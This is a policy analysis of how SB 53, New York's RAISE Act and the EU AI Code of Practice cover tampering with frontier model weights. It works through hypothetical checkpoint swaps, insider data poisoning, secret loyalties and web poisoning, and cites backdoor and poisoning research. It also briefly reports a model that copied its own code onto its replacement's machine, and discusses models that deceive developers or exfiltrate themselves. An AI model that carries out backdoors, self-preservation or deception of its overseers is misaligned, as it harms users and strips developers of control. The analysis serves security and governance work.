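# Unauthorized modification of model weights in California's SB 53 and the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

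## Ways a model's weights can be changed without authority

Two texts from 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, contain provisions on how companies that build the most advanced AI models should protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Protection from alteration is harder to define than protection from theft, because a company constantly alters its own model's weights during training, and someone who wants to make harmful changes can do so in several ways without opening the file that stores the weights. SB 53 mentions "unauthorized modification" of weights, while the Code deals mostly with access, release and theft. It is an open question how far either text covers changes made without opening the stored file.

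SB 53 is a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, and that took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Only frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security. The law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Independent experts wrote the Code, and it was published on July 10, 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).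 Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, puts the threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

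### How training sets the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each weight is the strength of one connection. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training, rather than an engineer, sets their values. The California statute similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The Code mostly calls weights "parameters".

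Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, a program measures how far the outputs fall short of the target, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

where the gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the error on that batch would rise if that weight grew a little. Engineers choose the step size. The gradient depends on the examples in the batch and on the way the program measures error, so a person who controls the examples, the measure or the code that does the arithmetic controls, to some degree, the new weights. Changing the old weights is only the most obvious way in.

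Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio, many of them from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Post-training makes the base model usable. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as example conversations. In another, reinforcement learning, people, another model or an automatic check score the model's outputs, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they often continue fine-tuning after release.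 The data and the measure of success differ between stages, but all these methods change the weights at every step.

During a training run, the current weights sit in the memory of the training chips. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved to storage. Checkpoints let engineers resume after a crash, go back to an earlier state, or start several post-training experiments from the same base. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper about tampering with AI systems, notes that developers routinely save checkpoints throughout training and record the model's error on held-out data with each one. A checkpoint is an ordinary but very large file, and someone with the right access can copy, delete or replace it. The weights of a running job are a different sort of target because their correct values change with each step.

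The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Such systems usually include a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. The model processes these instructions every time, much as it processes the user's words, so a new system prompt can change the answers a great deal without changing the weights.

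### Stealing weights and altering them

Security specialists treat theft as a failure of confidentiality, the property that outsiders cannot see or copy something. They treat tampering as a failure of integrity, the property that nobody can alter it without authority.

Stealing weights leaves the developer's own file unchanged, and the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of everything a developer has spent on computing, data and engineering, and warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version. An attacker who alters weights may take nothing, and the harm begins when the developer, believing the file is sound, serves the changed model to its own customers or uses it to help build the next one. Copying a file requires permission to read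 it, while replacing it requires permission to write. Changing weights through the training data requires neither, only a way to get text into the dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received far less attention than theft, for which the research institute RAND has already published a threat model and a defensive framework. They define integrity broadly, to cover the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and running the model. A definition limited to the stored weights would be just as coherent, but it would mean that some of the acts described below don't count as tampering with the model. They also distinguish two kinds of integrity attack: sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

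Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only when there are signs that the code belongs to a government agency. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and secret loyalties on one scale. A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, whereas a model with a fully general secret loyalty would act on it in many circumstances and by means that nobody had to specify beforehand.

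They also built a narrow version, and it shows how a loyalty gets into weights without anyone editing a number by hand. They started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly available models, and assembled 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of these, a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if the user acted on them, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others the user lacked those views, or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture did the rest. (Strictly speaking they trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside the originals, which is a common and cheap way to fine-tune.)

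*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists several indirect routes besides training examples: the environments in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, the training code, and the AI-based evaluators that developers use in the training pipeline. It also names AI models as possible culprits, because developers now use them to help produce the data that trains their successors. Banerjee and Aarne add ordinary users, since a coordinated group could keep giving a thumbs-up to the answers it wants to see more often if the company trains on those ratings.

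### Five test cases

The cases below differ in who acts, what that person has permission to do, and whether the act affects the weights directly, through training, or not at all. In each case, the developer falls under both SB 53 and the Code of Practice and keeps its weights private.

In case A, someone replaces a stored checkpoint with an altered one without approval. This may be an intruder who has broken into the developer's storage or an employee whose account can write to it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack. The attacker trains a poisoned version separately and then puts it where the legitimate weights were. With a leading model, the attacker would probably need a copy of the original to work on, so a swap may well begin with a theft. A cruder attacker could edit the stored file directly, setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, which would damage the model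 without giving it a new purpose. If the checkpoint comes from the middle of development, the developer resumes training from the altered file, and every later version is built on it.

The employee in case B works on post-training. Her job gives her access to the datasets, but the company's systems do not let her write to weight files. She adds poisoned examples to a dataset, such as a few hundred conversations that teach a backdoor. Her colleagues, acting with full authority, start the next scheduled training run, which processes the examples and writes the new weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an outsider would generally need somebody like her. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI, notes that insiders start with legitimate credentials and familiarity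 with the systems. It also relays an allegation, which Reuters took from a Chinese news source, that an intern sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. Little is public about that incident. Case B would have the same structure if the employee tampered with a reward signal instead of a dataset.

In Case C, a senior executive wants the model to secretly favour him in whatever work people give it, and he has that loyalty trained in through the normal approval process. Someone files a request, the right people sign it, engineers run the job from accounts permitted to run it, and the logs are accurate. Only the purpose is hidden. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might otherwise stop them. The case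 doesn't specify how much the people who signed understood, or whether the board knew anything.

In case D, an employee rewrites the system prompt without permission but leaves the weights unchanged. The product might then start to recommend one supplier or steer users away from a subject. To a user, this could look just like the result of case B, but a comparison inside the company would find the weights identical before and after. Restoring the old text would fully restore the old instructions. Banerjee and Aarne note in a footnote that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, but an earlier attack would have to have planted that backdoor, and there was none in case D.

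The attacker in case E has no connection with the company. He posts poisoned text on public websites and does nothing further. If the developer collects the text for pre-training, its own staff and software make the change to the weights. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, take this threat seriously because pre-training data comes from the public web, which outsiders can easily manipulate, and because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed barely changed with the size of the models they tested. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. An attacker of this kind cannot tell whether his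 pages will survive the developer's filters or have the effect he wants.

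## What SB 53 says about modifying unreleased weights

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the seventh subject is the use of "cybersecurity practices" to protect "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from "internal or external parties".

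A developer must therefore describe its approach and then follow it. The statute does not separately require developers to keep weights safe, and it sets no minimum level of protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it relies on transparency instead of particular standards.

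### The clause phrase by phrase

The chapter does not define "cybersecurity practices". In ordinary use, the term covers passwords, access permissions, encryption and monitoring of the machines that hold the weights. The term less clearly covers screening of training data, where the employee in case B does her damage.

The definition of a framework may limit the clause further. A frontier AI framework consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack,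 murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The weight-security item doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but a developer that wanted to do the minimum could argue that it need only describe protections against tampering that might lead to such an incident. On that argument, tampering that makes a model secretly favour one supplier would probably fall outside the clause.

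"Secure" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the developer tries to prevent unauthorized changes, or also that it can detect and undo them. The next item on the list, about identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, does little to clarify this, because tampering that has hurt nobody usually falls outside the definition of such an incident.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased", which matters because leading companies may let the public use a model through a website while keeping its weights private. If "unreleased" describes the weights, the clause protects them for as long as the company keeps them private. If it describes the model, as in "the weights of an unreleased model", the protection ends on launch day, when large numbers of people start to rely on the model and an attacker has more to gain from changing it. The next version, which developers often begin fine-tuning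 soon after a launch, would be protected only until its own launch.

Other wording in the statute supports counting a launch as a release. When a developer deploys a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's "release date". To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model that people can use only through a website therefore has a release date. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also used "release" this way when they described tools "released in open-source or closed-source formats".

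But these passages are about models, and a company can release a model without releasing its weights. Excluding published weights from the clause also makes sense, since nobody can protect them from transfer. So the better reading of the text alone is that privately held weights remain unreleased after the model launches. Oddly, this means the clause stops applying once a developer publishes a model's weights, even though an intruder could still replace the official download with a poisoned version.

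The chapter does not define "modification" either. Its rule for counting the computing power behind a model includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are modifications, which supports the argument that tampering with training modifies the weights. However, the rule is about a developer improving its own model, not about an attacker. "Transfer" covers sending a copy somewhere else. An intruder who studied the weights in place, without changing or copying them, would have neither modified nor transferred them.

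The phrase "internal or external parties" means that a developer's framework has to consider its own staff, and presumably contractors, as well as outsiders. The statute does not specify whose permission makes a change "authorized". This is the difficulty in case C, where the executive's request goes through the normal approval process. It is also unclear whether an AI model working inside the company is a "party", which normally means a person or an organisation.

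The tenth item on the list deals with AI models more directly. It requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Suppose a company uses a model to write training code, and the model slips in a change that makes its successor harder to monitor. If the possible harm were catastrophic, the tenth item would cover this whether or not a model can be a "party". But the item doesn't mention weights, and a developer could satisfy it by describing how staff supervise the model's work.

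### Weights of a model still in training

SB 53's definition of a model weight requires a parameter to be "adjusted through training", which is true of every parameter from the first step of a run. The difficulty is that the parameter must also be "in a frontier model".

A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. For example, a base model trained with 0.9×10^26 operations is not a frontier model, but it becomes one if the developer uses another 0.2×10^26 for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26.

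SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. So a company that also passes the revenue test for large frontier developers can be covered from the first day of its first big training run, even though the model may not count as a frontier model until much later.

Such a company might plan a run of 2×10^26 operations, and an intruder might alter the weights after 0.4×10^26, before the run passes the 10^26 threshold. Would the intruder have modified the weights of a frontier model?

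Under a literal reading of SB 53's definitions, the parameters of a model halfway through training are not "model weights" if the model has not yet used more than 10^26 operations. The developer's framework has to apply only to its frontier models, so the developer could leave the first half of the training run out of it.

The definition of a frontier developer suggests the opposite answer. Nobody could "initiate the training of" a frontier model if a model became one only after most of its training was over, so legislators must have been applying the term to unfinished models. A company's lawyer could reply that legislators wrote about intentions when they defined the developer but chose not to when they defined the model. Both arguments rest on the text alone. Including the unfinished model seems more sensible, because the effects of early tampering may survive into the finished model,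 and the attacker might have nothing left to do by the time the run crossed the threshold.

The gap seems to result from late changes to the bill. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) described a version in which the threshold of 10^26 operations determined who counted as a large developer, but the developer's duties applied to its foundation models, a term with no minimum amount of computing. The weights in the example would have belonged to a foundation model well before the halfway point. By September, the bill had moved the threshold into the definition of the model itself, excluding foundation models below it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other changes to concerns from opponents.

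SB 53 requires a regular review of some of its definitions, but this is unlikely to settle what counts as a release because "model weight" and "unreleased" are not on the list of terms for review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend any changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it.

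### Which changes a developer must report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (taking data out of a system) of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Unlike the framework clause, this definition includes access. It applies to both released and unreleased weights.

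The injury condition excludes many attacks that a security team would consider serious. Suppose an intruder replaces a checkpoint, as in case A, and engineers discover the swap a week before launch. Nobody has been hurt, so the company doesn't have to report it under this heading. Or suppose the backdoor in case B goes unnoticed, the model writes insecure code for a bank, and thieves use the flaw to take $400 million. The loss is purely financial, so it doesn't meet the injury condition, and it is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the same backdoor caused a hospital system to fail and a patient died, the company would have to report it, provided someone traced the death to the weights.

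The other three kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a frontier model resulting in death or bodily injury, and a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it need not injure anyone. A company might therefore have to report a model that deceived its engineers in order to alter its successor, but not an employee who did the same.

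The injury condition for weights was added late. In the July version that Bennett analysed, any unauthorized modification of a foundation model's weights was a critical safety incident, so the company in the checkpoint example would have had to report the swap after discovering it. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made since it had last passed the bill, which included narrowing certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm."

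The statute encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report on foundation models that are not frontier models. If the half-trained model in the earlier example is not yet a frontier model, a report about it would be voluntary even if the tampering had led to a death.

### Where the wording came from

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had tried a stricter approach the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections in place before training a covered model. Those protections had to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and "unsafe post-training modifications", and be appropriate to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-resourced groups. The phrase about modification was in the bill by June 2024, when the Assembly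 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised it.

SB 1047 treated modification differently from SB 53 in three ways. Its definition of post-training modification covered any means of changing a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing safeguards, or combining it with other software. The weights did not have to change, so even the system prompt in case D might have counted if it altered what the model could do. The bill also applied to unsafe modifications whether or not someone had authorized them, which would have made it easier to apply to the executive in case C, who has all the approvals he needs. But "post-training" seems to exclude poisoned pre-training data, as in case E, whereas SB 53 does not limit when a modification takes place.

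Its incident definition was based on risk instead of injury. Developers would have had to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through the critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify" a model. Its definition of a model weight was also broader, covering a parameter in any "artificial intelligence model", whereas SB 53 says "frontier model".

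Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passages of his veto message that the committee later quoted, he objected that the bill targeted only the largest models and didn't account for their use in high-risk settings. Those passages don't mention modification. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, became the basis for SB 53.

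By July 2025 SB 53 contained nearly all of today's wording on weights. As Bennett summarised it, a large developer had to describe "in specific detail" both its cybersecurity practices and how it secured unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The September version dropped "in specific detail" and merged the two subjects, so a developer's published framework now has to cover only cybersecurity practices "to secure" unreleased weights. The July wording would have required a developer to describe its cybersecurity in general, presumably including how it protected its datasets and training code, whether or not tampering with them counts as modifying weights. The enacted wording covers those protections only if their purpose is to secure the weights. Although the September version required less detail, it made the framework more binding by adding the words "comply with".

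None of the three legislative analyses of SB 53 from July and September 2025 explains why the clause covers "modification" as well as "transfer". Both committee analyses paraphrase the clause as protecting weights from "unauthorized access or modification", which replaces "transfer" with "access" and omits "unreleased". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the Senate's final vote, doesn't discuss the word "modification". It quotes a letter from the bill's sponsors, who wrote that some required parts of the safety protocols, including cybersecurity policies, "directly mirror recommendations" in the working group's report, but the letter gives no separate reason for covering modification.

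In other contexts, the committee staff warned that people can easily alter the parameters of open-source tools and use the results for deepfake pornography or propaganda, but the clause doesn't cover published weights. They also described an experiment in which an AI model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. This is close to the checkpoint swap in case A, with a model as the attacker, but the staff cited it as a sign of self-preservation and did not connect it to weight security.

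In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked legislators to make clear that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They were worried about liability for customers' changes rather than covert tampering inside a developer.

The September analysis contains weak evidence that the clause applies to training. Staff wrote that the bill would give some insight into "the processes from initial training of a foundation model" through to the period after deployment, but they were describing the transparency rules as a whole rather than explaining one word in one item.

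### New York's version

New York has copied the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments aligned it with California's law to fix this. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

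The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same wording on weights as California's SB 53, but it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each listed subject. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" it. A company that covered weight security in two vague sentences might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

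New York also keeps SB 53's definitions. In the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a model weight is a parameter in a frontier model, a frontier model is one that "was trained" above the threshold, and unauthorized modification is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's original version went further. Its categories of safety incident, listed in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, included unauthorized access to weights and the critical failure of controls on the ability to modify a model, much as SB 1047's did.

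New York has not defined "unreleased" either, but it may have an easier way to clarify the term. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists a section on rulemaking authority in its table of contents and assigns the act's implementation to an office within the Department of Financial Services. If that authority covers the framework requirements, the office could decide by rule whether a model counts as released when people use it online but its weights remain private.

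## What the EU Code says about theft, insiders and sabotage

New York copied California's wording, but the European rules on weight security start from a more general duty. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*) requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The article doesn't define "adequate" or mention weights, theft or modification.

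Some detail comes from a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides the interpretation of an EU law but creates no duties itself. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft, which they could do by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Most of these dangers involve a model leaving the provider's control, but breaking in to alter weights is also a cyberattack. Securing data sets is relevant to case B, in which an employee poisons a dataset without ever opening a weight file. *Recital 76*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions data poisoning by name, but that recital and the related Article 15(5) concern AI systems rather than models.

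### The aim of Commitment 6

Commitment 6 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes the Act's general duty more detailed. Signatories agree to provide adequate cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle" to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft acceptable.

This list leaves out accidental leaks, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures, which the recital includes. Of the three remaining dangers, only unauthorised access could include altering a model. An outsider who replaces a checkpoint, as in case A, gains unauthorised access in the process. It's less clear whether the term covers an employee who has permission to write to the storage but not to make this particular change. The employee in case B uses only the access her job gives her, and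 the attacker in case E doesn't access the company's systems at all.

The Code covers a wider range of harms than SB 53. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. A model that secretly favours one executive, as in case C, would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could qualify as a systemic risk under the Code if its effects were large enough.

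Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include at least insiders, non-state external threats, and any other attackers the company expects. The glossary describes non-state external threats as roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Because the goal depends on who the attackers are, not what they want, it applies to such a group whether it plans to copy the weights or alter them.

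Measure 6.2 requires signatories to meet the goal with appropriate protections, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix pairs each objective with a specific measure. A company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies it in its Model Report. Companies can also phase in their protections as a model becomes more capable. That makes sense for theft, because an early checkpoint is worth less to a thief, but less sense for tampering, which can have lasting effects even when it happens early.

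### Protecting stored and running weights

Appendix 4.2 covers unreleased parameters. All six of its objectives concern copies of the parameters or access to them, but its measures also give some protection against alteration.

| Objective | Listed measure | Effect on alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure registry of devices and locations | Shows where the copies are, but not whether their contents have changed |
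| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts when someone copies the parameters | Can limit who writes to the file, but the alerts are only for copying |
| Prevent access in storage and transport | Encryption, with the keys on a security chip | Makes a precise edit very hard without the key, but doesn't stop someone from corrupting the file |
| Prevent access in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not persist | Leaves fewer readable copies to edit |
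| Prevent access during use | Confidential computing, which isolates the running model in protected hardware | Makes it harder to alter weights in memory |
| Prevent physical access to the machines | Entry for required staff only, with regular inspections | Keeps intruders out, whatever they want to do |

Controls that stop people from reading a file often also stop them from writing to it, so these measures would help a great deal against the outsider in case A, but much less if he got past them. None of the listed measures involves comparing a stored file with the version the company approved, for example by checking a digital fingerprint. The word "integrity" appears twice in Appendix 4, once about network software and once about personnel.

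Appendix 4.3 covers the software through which people and programs access model parameters in use. Companies must authorise only the people and programs that need access, review those permissions at least every six months, and limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces. These measures make tampering harder. Another listed measure, limiting the rate of output, is useful only against theft, because it slows down a thief extracting hundreds of billions of numbers but doesn't hinder someone sending in a small change.

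### Insiders and sabotage

Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources. Their examples of insiders are senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that copy themselves outside the company. The definition also includes accidental leaks.

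An AI model can clearly be an insider under the Code, which settles a question that SB 53 leaves open. The employee in case B can be one too, since a training dataset is surely a sensitive resource. The executive in case C belongs to a group that the definition names, but someone would still have to argue that a fully approved training run was a "hostile operation".

Appendix 4.4 sets four objectives for dealing with insiders. The first requires companies to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage such access. The words "or write" are the closest the Code comes to mentioning that a person might alter parameters directly. But the employee in case B can only edit datasets, so the company might not have to check her background. The second objective is to train staff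 to recognise and report insider threats, and the third is to keep models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) so that the models can't copy themselves elsewhere.

The fourth objective, to reduce "the risk of sabotage to model training and use", is the only one of the Code's security objectives that mentions training. It doesn't specify who or what commits the sabotage. The appendix opens with a reference to sabotage "carried out by models", but only as one form of insider threat. Because the objective also covers use, it arguably applies to case D, in which an employee rewrites the system prompt without changing any weights.

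In the Code, "sabotage" probably covers more than attacks that make a model perform worse. The only measure the Code lists against sabotage is "checking training data for indications of tampering", and tampering with training data is a standard way to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne limit the term to attacks that degrade performance, which would exclude a secret loyalty if the model worked as well as before, but the Code doesn't adopt this distinction.

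A data check might catch the poisoned conversations in case B, depending on how thorough it was and whether the employee was in charge of it. The Code leaves both decisions to the company. The check would not catch a manipulated reward signal, malicious training code or a swapped checkpoint.

The Code appears to require more than checking the data, though a signatory could argue that it has to do only what Appendix 4 lists. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate protections "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that isn't exhaustive. A company that left its training code open to any employee would also have trouble showing that it had met a Security Goal that covers insiders.

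Case E fits Appendix 4.4 badly because the attacker isn't an insider and nobody tampered with the text the developer collected from his website. Measure 3.1 fits better because it mentions reviewing training data for "data poisoning or tampering". However, these reviews are one of eight example methods for gathering information about systemic risks, and a signatory can choose others. Commitment 5 also gives filtering training data as an example of how to make a model safer. A developer following the Code may well screen for text like his, but no passage clearly requires it to.

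### When protection begins and ends

Signatories must keep their security measures in place until they publish a model's parameters for download or securely delete them, even if the model has already launched on a website. The appendices refer to "unreleased" parameters, as SB 53 refers to "unreleased" weights, but in the Code the word must therefore include the private weights of a model that the public is already using.

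The starting point is less exact because the phrase "along the entire model lifecycle" doesn't specify a date. One of the Code's recitals confirms that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market, so Commitment 6 covers training, subject to the rule that lets companies phase in protections.

The duties can also end early, because a model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one general-purpose model with systemic risk whose parameters anyone can download. Companies therefore don't have to guard a model when a thief could get a better one for free. Under the glossary, such comparisons are between single versions of models, so a company has to consider each version separately.

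The number of exempt models depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. If the gap were six months, for example, a model that led the field at launch could become exempt about six months later, and a company's smaller, cheaper models might be exempt from launch. Commitment 6 would then apply mainly to the newest flagship models and to stronger models that companies have not yet launched.

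The text also doesn't specify how to judge whether a closed model is "inferior" to an open one when their strengths differ. A closed model might score lower overall but still be better at breaking into computers. Requiring it to be weaker in every capability that matters for systemic risk would suit the Code's purpose better than relying on an average, since a thief might want the model for that one skill.

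Whichever comparison a company uses, the exemption makes sense only for theft. Suppose a hospital relies on an older closed model that has become exempt. Nobody has much reason to steal it, because a better one is free, but a backdoor in it could harm patients just as badly as before. And if a company used an exempt model to produce training data or grade outputs, someone could alter that model to influence a newer one that Commitment 6 covers.

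Unfinished models raise a similar problem, because a checkpoint from early in a training run may be much weaker than the best open model even if the finished model will be the strongest in the world. If each checkpoint counts as a version, the early ones are exempt, which would leave a gap like the one SB 53's computing threshold creates. But the glossary's examples of versions are models with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, not checkpoints. Exempting the early part of every run would also be hard to reconcile with protection over the entire lifecycle.

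Exempt models are still subject to Article 55(1)(d), which contains no such exemption, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code's other commitments, including the one on incident reporting, also still apply to these models.

### Which incidents signatories must report

The EU Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report an incident if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days if it led to a death. The deadline is fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

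Cybersecurity breaches include "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The Code doesn't mention modification here, but both terms can cover it. The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so access alone is apparently enough. The intrusion in case A would meet this definition even if the intruder took nothing, and breaking in to replace a file is a cyberattack in any case.

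If engineers discovered the swap a week before launch, the company would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days, provided the breach was serious. Under SB 53, it would not have to report the same swap as an unauthorized modification, because the injury condition would not be met. The Code also covers the earlier example of the bank that loses money through a backdoored model's insecure code, because the model would have contributed, at least indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach.

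The rules are weaker for case B if colleagues find the backdoor before it does any damage. The employee had permission to use the dataset and took nothing from it, so "exfiltration" seems the wrong word. The event might only count as a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. After a near miss, a company may have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report, but a near miss has no reporting deadline of its own.

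### How the drafts changed

References to tampering increased as the Code developed, but the final version protects training data and code less explicitly than the previous draft did.

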